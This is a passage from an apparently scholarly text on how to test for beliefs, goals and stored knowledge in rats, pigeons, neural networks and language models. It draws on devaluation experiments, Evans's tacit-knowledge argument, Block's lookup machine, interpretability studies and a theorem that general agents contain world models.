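Rey conceded that the farmer's influence on the hens was not "of the right sort". But if the right sort is influence that works through beliefs, an observer seems to need to know which processes involve beliefs before using the test to identify them.

Pylyshyn replies that every psychological experiment relies on the same judgement. Experimenters who tell people to attend to one picture and ignore another assume that the instruction works through its meaning and not through its loudness or length. So the judgement is usually easy, and critics make it too, but it may still depend on what the test is supposed to establish.

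A better defence is that observers can check the path of influence without first deciding that it involves beliefs. One check is to vary form and content separately, as with the fire bell. If a spoken sentence, a note and a gesture with the same meaning all have the same effect, and a similar sound with another meaning does not, loudness or length cannot explain the result. Another check is to see what happens when the information is false. If behaviour still follows the information, the influence runs through what the system represents. For example, someone who mistakes a film set for a crash still phones the emergency services. By contrast, when the robot takes the wrong chip from a mislabelled drawer, the circuit it builds depends on the actual chip rather than the one its program represents.

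The stomach passes both checks, because a false report of an audit in any language might upset it, but it is not sensitive to goals. A patient who wanted more acid for a medical test could not produce it just because it would be useful, though she might manage it by thinking about her taxes. Phoning, by contrast, does depend on goals, since someone who believes there is an emergency but wants the victim to come to harm will not phone. With all three rows of the table in place, the test is therefore not circular for people, although observers may still disagree about whether some changes make sense.

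For animals and machines, the test also assumes that the subject has beliefs for the experimenter to change. Karg and colleagues let chimpanzees look through a mask, but when the animals' gaze-following stayed the same, nobody could tell whether they had learned nothing about the mask or had learned something that does not affect gaze-following. The person looking at the Müller-Lyer lines resolves this doubt by giving a second response, which shows that she knows their real length. An animal would also have to give a second response that shows what it has learned.

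Baerends's wasps come close. A wasp that visited her burrow repeatedly might have forgotten what she saw there. But an inspection affected how much food she brought later, so she could retain information from inside the nest and act on it. If the repeated visits were inspections, they were impenetrable to that information. But if she went in only to turn round and pull the food in, knowing what was inside would have given her no reason to stop.

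## Testing whether behaviour is directed at a goal

Someone who phones for an ambulance does so partly because she wants help to come. Explaining an animal's behaviour in the same way requires evidence that the animal has a goal, and reaching the same end state every time is not enough. A marble released from any point on the rim of a bowl settles at the bottom, but gravity and friction explain its path without a goal.

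In 1890 the psychologist William James suggested looking at what happens when something is in the way. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they stick to the card instead of moving round it. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo climbs it or finds another route. His goal stays the same while his movements change, which is the kind of variety Bennett's unity condition requires. But Pylyshyn's stream also flows round hills, so a detour alone doesn't show that a system represents the outcome.

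### Belief and desire as separate requirements

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two requirements for calling an animal's action intentional, that is, done for a purpose. The action must depend on a belief that it causes a certain outcome, and on a desire for that outcome. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995), a reply to critics, repeats that the belief and the desire must also combine rationally. Dickinson's later definition of goal-directed action, in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* (Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science), has the same parts. The animal must represent the causal link between the action and the outcome, and how much the outcome is worth to it now.

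A woman pressing the button on a coffee machine meets both requirements if she would stop on learning that the machine was broken and would also stop if she lost her taste for coffee. An experimenter can't tell a rat that a lever no longer works or that its food has gone bad, but can arrange for the rat to find out.

### Making the outcome unattractive

The test for desire is called outcome devaluation. In an experiment that Christopher Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet, while another kind arrived whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then let the rats eat one kind and injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to make that kind unattractive. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no food. Rats that had learned to dislike the pellets they used to earn pressed less than rats that had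 learned to dislike the free ones.

Both groups had been ill, so illness in general cannot explain the difference. No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not learn then that pressing was followed by something nasty, which alone might have reduced their pressing. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are nasty. If the sight of the lever triggered pressing, as Thorndike thought the sight of the cage triggered his cats' movements, the two groups should have pressed equally often.

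Hurley describes a complication in *Making sense of animals*. Once rats associate sugar with nausea, they immediately become less likely to approach the place where it arrives, but they keep pressing a lever for it until they have tasted it again. It seems they must discover their new dislike before it can affect what they do to get the sugar. Similarly, a person who was ill after eating oysters may not find out that they now disgust her until her next plate of them.

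Changes in appetite have a similar effect. Dickinson and G. R. Dawson found that switching a rat from hunger to thirst changes how it works for sugar solution only if it has previously drunk the solution while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson point out that a researcher would naturally expect a rat to want the solution more when it is thirsty than when it is hungry. If the switch made no difference, the researcher might conclude that the rat was not acting for a purpose. So when devaluation doesn't change an animal's behaviour, the action may be automatic, or the experimenter may not yet have changed what the animal wants.

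### How goals give way to habits

Long training can make an action insensitive to devaluation. In 1982 Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, stopping after 100 rewarded presses in one group and 500 in another. Devaluing the food then reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. Psychologists call the second group's behaviour a habit, because the situation triggers the action regardless of what the outcome is now worth. Such a habit is a learned special-purpose mechanism, even though the action was at first directed at a goal.

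According to Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, Dickinson reported in 1985 that rats press a lever less after devaluation but do not stop altogether. One explanation is that a goal and a habit can both contribute to the same action, and devaluation removes only the goal's contribution. The amount of training alone doesn't determine whether an action becomes a habit. In 2010 Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found that rats with two actions available, each earning a different food, remained sensitive to devaluation even after long training.

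The effect of long training has been harder to find in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) described five failed attempts to produce habits through extra training. Three preregistered experiments in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) tested the role of belief instead of desire. People pressed a key that made a reward more likely, some for three days. The researchers then changed the task so that pressing made the reward less likely. People who had practised for three days cut back just as much as those who had practised less.

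These results show that researchers can't assume an action is a habit just because a person has repeated it many times. They don't show that people lack habits, because volunteers may pay closer attention in a laboratory than at home, and three days is short compared with years of making the same coffee. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, also warn that researchers will mistake goal-directed actions for habits if they fail to make the outcome unattractive enough. Someone who still likes chocolate a little after eating a bowl of it has a reason to keep working for more.

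### Breaking the link between action and outcome

To test for belief, researchers keep the outcome attractive but change what brings it about. In 1980 Lynn Hammond trained thirsty rats to press a lever that gave them a small chance of water with each press. Hammond then gave them the same chance of water when they did not press. Water followed a press as often as before, but pressing no longer made water more likely, and the rats pressed less. If rewards strengthened a response simply by following it, one would expect the rats to keep pressing as before. Free water could also reduce pressing by making rats less thirsty or keeping them busy drinking, so the best experiments use two actions with different rewards and check whether free rewards of one kind mainly reduce the action that used to earn them.

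A more drastic method is to reverse the link between an action and its effect. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger tested 40 chicks with a food cup that moved when they did. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far, so walking towards the cup widened the gap and walking away from it narrowed the gap. For the other 20, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so they could catch it by walking towards it.

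The chicks in the looking-glass condition kept running after the cup, which retreated at twice their speed, and reached the food only about 30 per cent of the time. Food doesn't move like this outside the laboratory, so a mechanism for walking towards food and a belief that walking towards food brings it closer would produce the same behaviour almost everywhere. Heyes and Dickinson use this point against researchers who treat well-adapted behaviour as evidence of purpose. Evolution can fit a mechanism to an animal's usual surroundings so well that only an unusual situation reveals the mechanism.

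The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that a 30 per cent success rate might be enough to maintain a false belief that approaching the cup worked. Heyes and Dickinson replied with the record of a pigeon that had learned to expect food after a small visual signal, and pecked at the signal. They then arranged for the food to arrive only if the pigeon did not peck. The pigeon pecked, got no food and gradually stopped. Food then followed the signal again, which made the pigeon peck again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

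If the pigeon had believed that pecking brought food, the meals it got without pecking should have weakened that belief. Instead, they restored the pecking. This is strong evidence that pecking was a reaction to a signal for food and not a means of getting it. The evidence about the chicks is less direct, because Heyes and Dickinson infer that the chicks' behaviour would follow the same pattern. Even for the pigeon, the test applies only to the pecking, and the bird may still have represented that food was coming.

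Rats show why researchers should test each action separately. Hurley's account of their behaviour gives these results:

| Action | When sugar becomes unattractive | When the action no longer brings food |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the place where food arrives | Declines at once | Continues |
| Pressing a lever | Declines after the rat has tasted the sugar again | Declines |

Approaching the food depends on what the food is worth but not on whether approaching helps, so approach fails the requirement for belief. Pressing meets both requirements.

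Passing both tests doesn't show that a rat can use what it knows about the lever for anything else. Hurley thinks we can still say that the rat acts for a reason, because animals can have "islands of practical rationality". For example, a monkey might see that A dominates B and B dominates C, infer that A dominates C, and use this to pursue various social goals. Yet it might be unable to make the same kind of inference about which of three trees has the most fruit. If Hurley is right, an animal can act on beliefs and goals in one part of its life while falling well short of Stich's inferential promiscuity.

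### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) propose a way to calculate how probable it is that a system is an agent when an observer can only watch its behaviour. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. They describe an agent by its goal, and work out its outputs by assuming that it usually chooses the best available action. A falling stone could be described as an agent whose goal is to reach the ground, but an observer would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly.

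Let D be the probability that the device hypothesis gives to the outputs, given the inputs, and let A be the probability that the agent hypothesis gives to them. Each is a weighted average, D over all the rules under consideration and A over all the goals. If the two hypotheses are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is described as a device, its next move depends only on its last move and what is in the cell in front of it. These have 24 combinations, and a rule assigns one of four moves to each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. If it is described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons, each equally likely before any moves are observed. Both kinds of description allow for mistakes.

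When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis, so the probability of an agent was 99.9 per cent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the device hypothesis. An agent doesn't have to be efficient. One path to the blue balloon took 66 steps, although the shortest took 36, and the agent hypothesis was still much more probable because few simple rules would have led the triangle there at all.

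The equal starting probabilities matter when the path is short, but a long path can outweigh them. If an observer thought beforehand that only one such triangle in a thousand was an agent, the straight path to the magenta balloon would raise the probability to just under one half.

Assumptions about how agents behave can affect the result much more. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to another. On the assumption that agents never change their goals, the device hypothesis made this path about a trillion times as probable as the agent hypothesis did. Orseau and colleagues then analysed the same path but allowed for changes of goal, with a probability that declined over time, and the agent hypothesis was favoured by about 700 trillion to one.

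The list of goals is another such assumption. The triangle that ran in circles counted as a device partly because "run in circles" was not one of the four goals. The formula also divides all the probability between agents and devices, even when neither describes the behaviour well. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, both hypotheses fitted badly, but the formula still gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device.

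Orseau and colleagues also consider much larger sets of rules and goals, in which each extra bit needed to write a description as a computer program halves its prior probability. This prior limits how strong the evidence for an agent can be, even though it seems more neutral. Suppose a general planning program takes c bits. Any agent can then be rewritten as a device that contains the planner and the agent's goal, which adds c bits to the description. The behaviour can therefore favour an agent by at most 2ᶜ to one, however long the observer watches. If the prior also penalises devices for slow calculation but doesn't penalise agents for time spent planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's goal. An observer can't tell from the behaviour which of these priors is correct.

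The method can also give a different result from the tests that Heyes and Dickinson proposed. One of Orseau and colleagues' examples is a neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network chooses a move directly from the current position, without looking ahead. A list of its weights would be enormous, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well, so the network counts as an agent under this method. But if someone changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, the network would keep playing the old moves until someone retrained it. By the standard of the rat experiments, its play is closer to a very elaborate habit.

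### Separating goals from ability in language models

A system may fail to reach a goal because it doesn't pursue it, or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

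A score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure each block as often as it liked, but measurements were typically off by about 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues also asked each model only to estimate a block's height. They used its errors to simulate how tall a tower it would build if it measured equally well in the tower task.

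Suppose random choices produce towers averaging 15 centimetres, and a model measures accurately enough that it could average 18. If its towers average 17, its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gains two of the three centimetres it could have gained over random choices. A second model measures less accurately and could average only 17. If it does average 17, its goal-directedness is 1, even though its towers are no taller than the first model's.

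Everitt and colleagues tested eight models available in spring 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something more general than skill at any one task.

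The score depends on the assumption that a model tries its hardest when given a single small task. A model may also stop early because developers often train models to keep their answers short. Everitt and colleagues accept that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, not what other goals it might have. A high score also does not show that a model represents the outcome, because a mechanism that turned instructions into suitable actions without representing it would score just as well.

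Everitt and colleagues came closer to testing desire when they told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Its performance fell, but improved somewhat when they told the model to "really go for it". The model may have valued the outcome less after the first prompt and more after the second, or it may have learned from its training text that careless work tends to follow discouraging remarks.

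### Looking for the goal inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with a search for internal representations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. It did equally well when they rotated or reflected the map or swapped the start and the goal, so it was not relying on a preference for particular directions.

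Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up on 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, the model was drawn to the key much as a rat is drawn to the place where food arrives, whether or not going there helps.

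To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes, like those of Slocum and colleagues, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of the cells correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it reconstructed walls much less clearly. Another probe predicted the model's next move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, using activity from just after the model had reasoned about the problem.

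Arghal and colleagues used the reconstructed map to check whether the model's wrong moves made sense given what it seemed to believe. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This separates belief from goal, as Heyes and Dickinson wanted, because a model that misjudges where the goal is may still be trying to reach it. But there are only four possible moves, and two of them are often equally good, so many wrong moves would be right by chance on an inaccurate map. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed one.

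A probe can find information that the model never uses. Arghal and colleagues therefore replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, so they did not establish that the map they had found guides the model. They also did not change the value of the goal. The nearest equivalent of the rat experiment would be to tell the model partway along its route that the goal square now loses points, and see whether it turns back.

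### Whether goals are only in the observer's description

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Suppose a mouse runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or relief from hunger. It might want the cheese now, or want to secure it for later. An observer has to choose a description of the goal before measuring anything, and the result depends on that choice. The paper concludes that a measurement of goal-directedness only shows how well a certain model fits the system.

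They also doubt that researchers can tell whether a system has a goal by looking inside it. Two systems may pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms, and part of the goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse that only represents something yellow is searching for cheese. To illustrate the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks to sort data, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, however, because a network that sorts points into two groups isn't selecting actions to bring about an outcome. Arghal and colleagues also had some success by reading a model's activity instead of its weights.

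Mathematical work on "as-if" agency, the study of when a system behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, whatever is going on inside, strengthens the objection. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that any behaviour without randomness is the only best behaviour for some combination of goal and environment, and that no behaviour with randomness is. There is therefore a goal and environment for which the marble's behaviour is the only best one. McGregor and colleagues take their work to cast doubt on whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in the way Orseau and colleagues propose.

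One way to reduce this freedom is to take the system's internal states into account. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) require the attributed beliefs to change according to Bayes' rule and the actions to be the best given those beliefs. Suppose an observer interprets a device's current state as a belief that food is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. The device then receives a signal that, on this interpretation, is twice as likely if the food is in the left-hand box as if it is in the right-hand one. The device should now believe that the food is in the left-hand box with a probability of two-thirds. If the signal leaves its state unchanged, the interpretation fails, because that state still represents a belief that the boxes are equally likely.

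Biehl and Virgo's condition rules out many interpretations but still allows some strange ones. It requires only that beliefs be consistent, so the attributed beliefs may concern a world that exists only in the interpretation. The condition is also too strict for real animals, which don't follow Bayes' rule exactly.

A better reply is Dennett's answer to the lectern example, that an attribution has to yield new predictions. A goal invented to fit the marble's path yields none. The goal of getting sugar predicts that a rat will press less once it dislikes sugar, which could have turned out false. Hurley adds that a fact can depend partly on the framework people use to describe it and still be a fact about the world. Observers choose what to count as a goal, but their choice doesn't affect whether the rat presses less.

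The same kind of experiment can answer some of the questions about the mouse. Researchers could let it eat cheese until it wanted no more and then see whether it still worked for grain. If it did, its goal in running for the cheese was not just any food. In a similar experiment by Robert Rescorla and Ruth Colwill in 1985, rats learned a different action for each of two foods. When the experimenters devalued one food, the rats mainly cut back on the action that had earned it.

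Some distinctions between goals can't be tested. If a mouse can't represent the difference between this piece of cheese and an identical one, there may be no fact about which of them it wants. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a measurement can't supply such a fact, and they accept that attributing goals may still be useful in practice. An observer can still discover, by moving the cheese, that the mouse isn't simply running to the left-hand corner, even without a complete description of its goal.

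## Telling stored knowledge from a long list of responses

A sceptic can explain away the devaluation experiments with rats by adding a case to a list of responses: the rat presses the lever for sugar unless sugar has made it ill and it has tasted sugar since. If the list can be any length, it can match anything a system with beliefs and goals would do. An observer therefore needs evidence about how a system produces its responses to show that it works them out from stored knowledge.

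### Two grammars for the same language

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the philosopher W. V. Quine raises this problem about grammar. He imagines two systems of English grammar, an old-fashioned one based on Latin and a more streamlined one, that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first system and boys at another from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit what every boy says, but each guides only the half who learned it. For Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it, so a visitor could find out which system a boy uses by asking him.

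Native speakers can't state most of the rules of their language. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that they still unconsciously follow one particular set of rules. Quine accepts that they must have some habit of building sentences from parts, since they can produce endlessly many. But he asks what it could mean to say that they use one set of rules and not another that allows the same sentences. One grammar might build "Mary saw John" from "Mary" and "saw John", and another from "Mary saw" and "John". Asking speakers which division is right doesn't help, because linguists don't yet know what would make either answer right.

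Quine allows that there is an answer, but says the difference must show up in something speakers are disposed to do besides accepting sentences, such as making some inferences and not others. Mistakes in perception might also reveal the difference. In a 1965 experiment, Jerry Fodor and Thomas Bever played people sentences interrupted by a click, and people tended to report the click as closer to a boundary between major phrases than it was. Two grammars that divide a sentence differently would predict different mistakes, although later researchers questioned whether the mistakes arose in hearing the click or in reporting it.

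Chomsky's main reply was that scientists in every field have to choose between theories that fit the same data. According to King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, most philosophers think this reply succeeded, but King disagrees. Chomsky is right that the problem isn't unique to grammar, but Quine's request for evidence is still reasonable, and a much smaller language shows what that evidence could be.

### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

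In his 1981 essay *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge*, Gareth Evans describes a language with ten names, such as *a* and *b*, and ten predicates, such as *F* and *G*. Each sentence combines one name with one predicate, so the language has a hundred sentences. If *a* stands for John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

One theory of this language lists the meaning of each sentence separately. The other has an entry for each of the twenty words, and a rule that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to whatever its name stands for. The two theories give every sentence the same meaning, so a speaker's answers about what sentences mean can't favour either. But they make different predictions about what happens when the speaker's abilities change.

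| Change | With a separate entry for each sentence | With an entry for each word |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The speaker has to learn every sentence | The speaker understands new sentences made of familiar words |
| Damage | One sentence can disappear while the rest remain | All ten sentences containing a word disappear together |
| Revision | Correcting one sentence leaves the others as they were | Correcting a word changes all ten sentences that contain it |

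Suppose a learner finds out what *a* means in combination with each of ten predicates, and what *F* means in combination with each of ten names. That takes 19 sentences, because *Fa* belongs to both groups. She can tell what *b* contributes by comparing *Fa* with *Fb*, and what *G* contributes by comparing *Fa* with *Ga*. If she stores an entry for each word, she can understand the other 81 sentences when she first hears them, whereas if she stores whole sentences, she still has to learn those 81 meanings.

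Now suppose an illness leaves her unable to understand exactly ten sentences, all of which contain *a*. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten sentences from a hundred, and only 20 of them consist of all the sentences that contain a particular word. If the illness had destroyed ten independent entries at random, the chance of such a pattern would be about one in 870 billion.

Suppose she believes that *F* means "is bald" and then learns from one conversation about John that it means "has a shaved head". If she has a single entry for *F*, she should immediately understand the other nine *F* sentences differently, whereas if she has a hundred separate entries, she would need a reason to revise each one.

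Evans thought that evidence about learning and loss would be strong, but that an account of the speaker's nervous system would be decisive. Wright thinks the reverse, because the patterns of learning and loss would determine which account of the nervous system to accept. In practice, researchers would probably use each kind of evidence to correct the other.

### One inner cause for many responses

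Evans meant the second theory as a claim about causes. A speaker who fits it should have twenty inner states, one for each word. The states for the two words in a sentence should help cause her response to it, and each state should help cause her responses to ten sentences. Like thirst in Miller's experiments, a state for *a* would connect many situations with many responses. A speaker who fits the first theory has a hundred separate states instead.

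Martin Davies turned this into a general requirement. A system tacitly knows a theory only if the causes of its responses have the same structure as the derivations in the theory. If the theory derives ten meanings from one entry, one inner state must be a common cause of the ten corresponding responses. That state need not resemble a written sentence. It also need not be a belief, since it may serve only one purpose, like the grammar in Stich's example.

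A state can carry information without causing any of the relevant responses. Stabler (1981), in *Issues in the Foundations of Cognitive Psychology*, discusses locust nerve signals that accurately encode wing position. When researchers replaced these signals with random ones, the locust flew as well as before. An observer could read the wing position from the signals, but the locust apparently did not use this information. To meet Davies's requirement, researchers would have to change a state and see whether the expected responses change with it.

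Damage can provide such a change, but the resulting pattern of loss may have more than one explanation. In a double dissociation, one patient loses one ability and keeps a second, while another patient shows the reverse. Researchers often infer that the two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. Davies argues in *Double Dissociation* that this may be the best explanation but is never the only possible one. A speaker of Evans's language might store all hundred sentences whole, with the ten *a* sentences side by side, so that a small injury destroyed all ten. Evidence about learning would then be useful, because storing sentences side by side would not help her understand a new one.

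Wright also objects that someone could keep the list of a hundred meanings and add that a single state of the nervous system helps produce the speaker's response to every sentence containing *a*. This would explain the patterns of learning and loss without saying that the state represents John. The second theory also has twenty-one entries, counting the rule for combining words, but Evans describes only twenty states. On his account, anyone who has the state for *a* is disposed to combine it correctly with predicates, so nothing in the speaker corresponds to the rule.

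The first objection seems right that a common cause shows the speaker doesn't have a hundred unrelated responses, but doesn't by itself show what the state is about. Wright suggests a looser way of matching a theory to a speaker, and illustrates it with homing pigeons. A theorist would first write a program that could guide a pigeon home using the information its senses provide, and then ask whether the bird's nervous system embodies that program. The program's parts would not have to match separate states one for one. This avoids the problem of the missing twenty-first state, but Wright admits that philosophers still have to explain what "embody" means.

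### Block's conversation machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for a person in a typed conversation by looking up its replies. A huge team of programmers has already written out every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine was no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

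During that hour, the machine would seem to pass most of the tests for belief. If the judge mentioned early on that a well had dried up, this could affect the machine's later remarks about farming, property prices or dinner. But the machine would not show the patterns Evans described. Deleting one entry from its list would spoil its reply at one point in one conversation, but it would still reply correctly if the judge asked the same thing in slightly different words.

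No real machine could store such a table. Suppose the judge has a thousand sensible remarks to choose from at each of twenty turns. That allows a million possible sequences for the first two turns and 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ for all twenty. The machine's own remarks don't add to this number, because it needs only one reply to each sequence. The Sun contains about 10⁵⁷ atoms, so even at one atom per entry, the table would take the atoms of about a thousand suns. A ten-turn conversation would still need 10³⁰ entries, whereas a language model might have a trillion (10¹²) adjustable numbers.

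The programmers could save space by giving one reply to many different sequences of turns. But the machine would then need to recognise which sequences were alike, so it would no longer be just a list. A real system that can respond sensibly to almost anything for twenty turns must therefore be using regularities in language or in the world. This doesn't show that it has beliefs, since each regularity may serve only one narrow purpose. A complete list is feasible when a test has a few thousand questions that the system's designers have seen, which is a good reason to keep test questions secret.

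Objecting that the list would be impractically large does not fully answer Block, because he was arguing about what intelligence is. If the machine could exist in principle and would lack intelligence, then intelligence is not just a capacity for sensible behaviour. Realists such as Stich can accept that conclusion. Dennett can reply that observers meet only systems of limited size, none of which could converse so flexibly from a list.

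### What researchers have found inside trained networks

A system of limited size can still produce the right answers in unexpected ways. Centaur is a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychological experiments, using more than ten million choices from 160 of them. Its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested other language models on one of the tasks, in which people make two choices in succession to earn rewards. These models had no special training on the task and received only retrieved information about its structure, but they matched human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. A close match with human choices is therefore weak evidence that a model makes them in the way people do, although the result doesn't show how Centaur itself works.

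Researchers can learn more by examining and changing the parts of a network. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues did this in 2024 with several language models, including Llama 3 8B, as the models answered simple arithmetic questions. A small set of artificial neurons did much of the computation, and each responded to a narrow pattern. For example, one might respond when the answer lay between 150 and 180, and another when one of the numbers was even. Each neuron made the answers that fitted its pattern slightly more likely, and the right answer usually became the most likely because it fitted the most patterns. Switching off the neurons that responded to a particular problem reduced the model's accuracy on it more than switching off the same number of other neurons.

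The model's method of addition is somewhere between a list of stored answers and a general rule. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 helps produce many correct answers, so the model has not stored each sum separately. But the researchers found no single procedure, such as adding the digits and carrying, that produced all the answers.

Other networks do learn a general procedure for arithmetic. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible problems. The network first memorised those answers and did badly on the rest. After much more training, it also solved nearly all the problems it had never seen. They found that it was now treating the numbers as angles and using trigonometry to add them. The two studies show that a network's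 method depends on its task and training, so neither result applies automatically to the much more capable models of 2026.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network had learned a law of nature. They trained it on simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it a little more to predict the force on each planet. If the network already relied on Newton's law of gravity, it should have learned this easily. But the forces it predicted were badly wrong. The formulas that best fitted them looked nothing like Newton's law, and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

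The network may not have needed forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who knows a planet's ellipse can predict its position. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues report that what the network learns depends on how researchers set it up. When they had it predict positions as continuous quantities and trained it on slightly noisy data, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it came to represent forces. Like the boys in Quine's two schools, the networks produced much the same predictions by different rules, and the researchers could tell them apart by looking inside them.

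### A theorem about agents with many goals

These studies concern particular networks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, whatever its design. A model here means approximate probabilities for what will happen immediately after each action in each state.

The theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always has at least two possible actions. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, with probabilities that never change. The agent can see which state it is in and never acts at random.

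A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time.

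Suppose a robot can press a stiff door handle, and the door opens on 20 per cent of attempts. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a choice of two goals, each involving a hundred attempts:

- Raise your left arm first, and then have the door open at most *k* times.
- Raise your right arm first, and then have the door open more than *k* times.

The robot's first movement shows which outcome it treats as more likely. It should raise its right arm if *k* is 5, because the door will almost certainly open more than five times, and its left arm if *k* is 50. A perfect robot would switch arms at *k* = 20, where the chance of at most *k* openings first exceeds one half. A robot with δ = 0.2 could switch only at 19 or 20. The experimenter can therefore estimate the probability as about 0.2 without looking inside the robot.

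For a true probability *P*, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most:

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, returning to the handle and getting the required result, so a hundred attempts plus the first arm movement make a depth of 201. If *P* and δ are both 0.2, the error is at most √(0.32 / 160), or about 0.045. Making the goals a hundred times deeper reduces this limit by a factor of ten. The formula also shows that an agent may know little about rare events. If the door opened only once in a thousand attempts, the possible error at a depth of 201 would be about 0.0035, more than three times the true probability.

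Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if all its goals must be achieved at the next step. An observer can't work out the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect. This fits the idea that a list of immediate reactions is enough for a simple life.

The experiments tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. Even so, the recovered probabilities were fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

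### What the theorem leaves open

Agents with ordinary goals may reveal much less about their environment. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* considers an agent that always seeks the same rewards. In almost every environment, it has exactly one best action in each state. If there are 20 states and five actions, someone who knew nothing about the environment beforehand would therefore learn 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46, bits from the agent's choices. That is less than half a bit for each of the hundred combinations of state and action, whereas the theorem's goals can reveal each probability to any precision.

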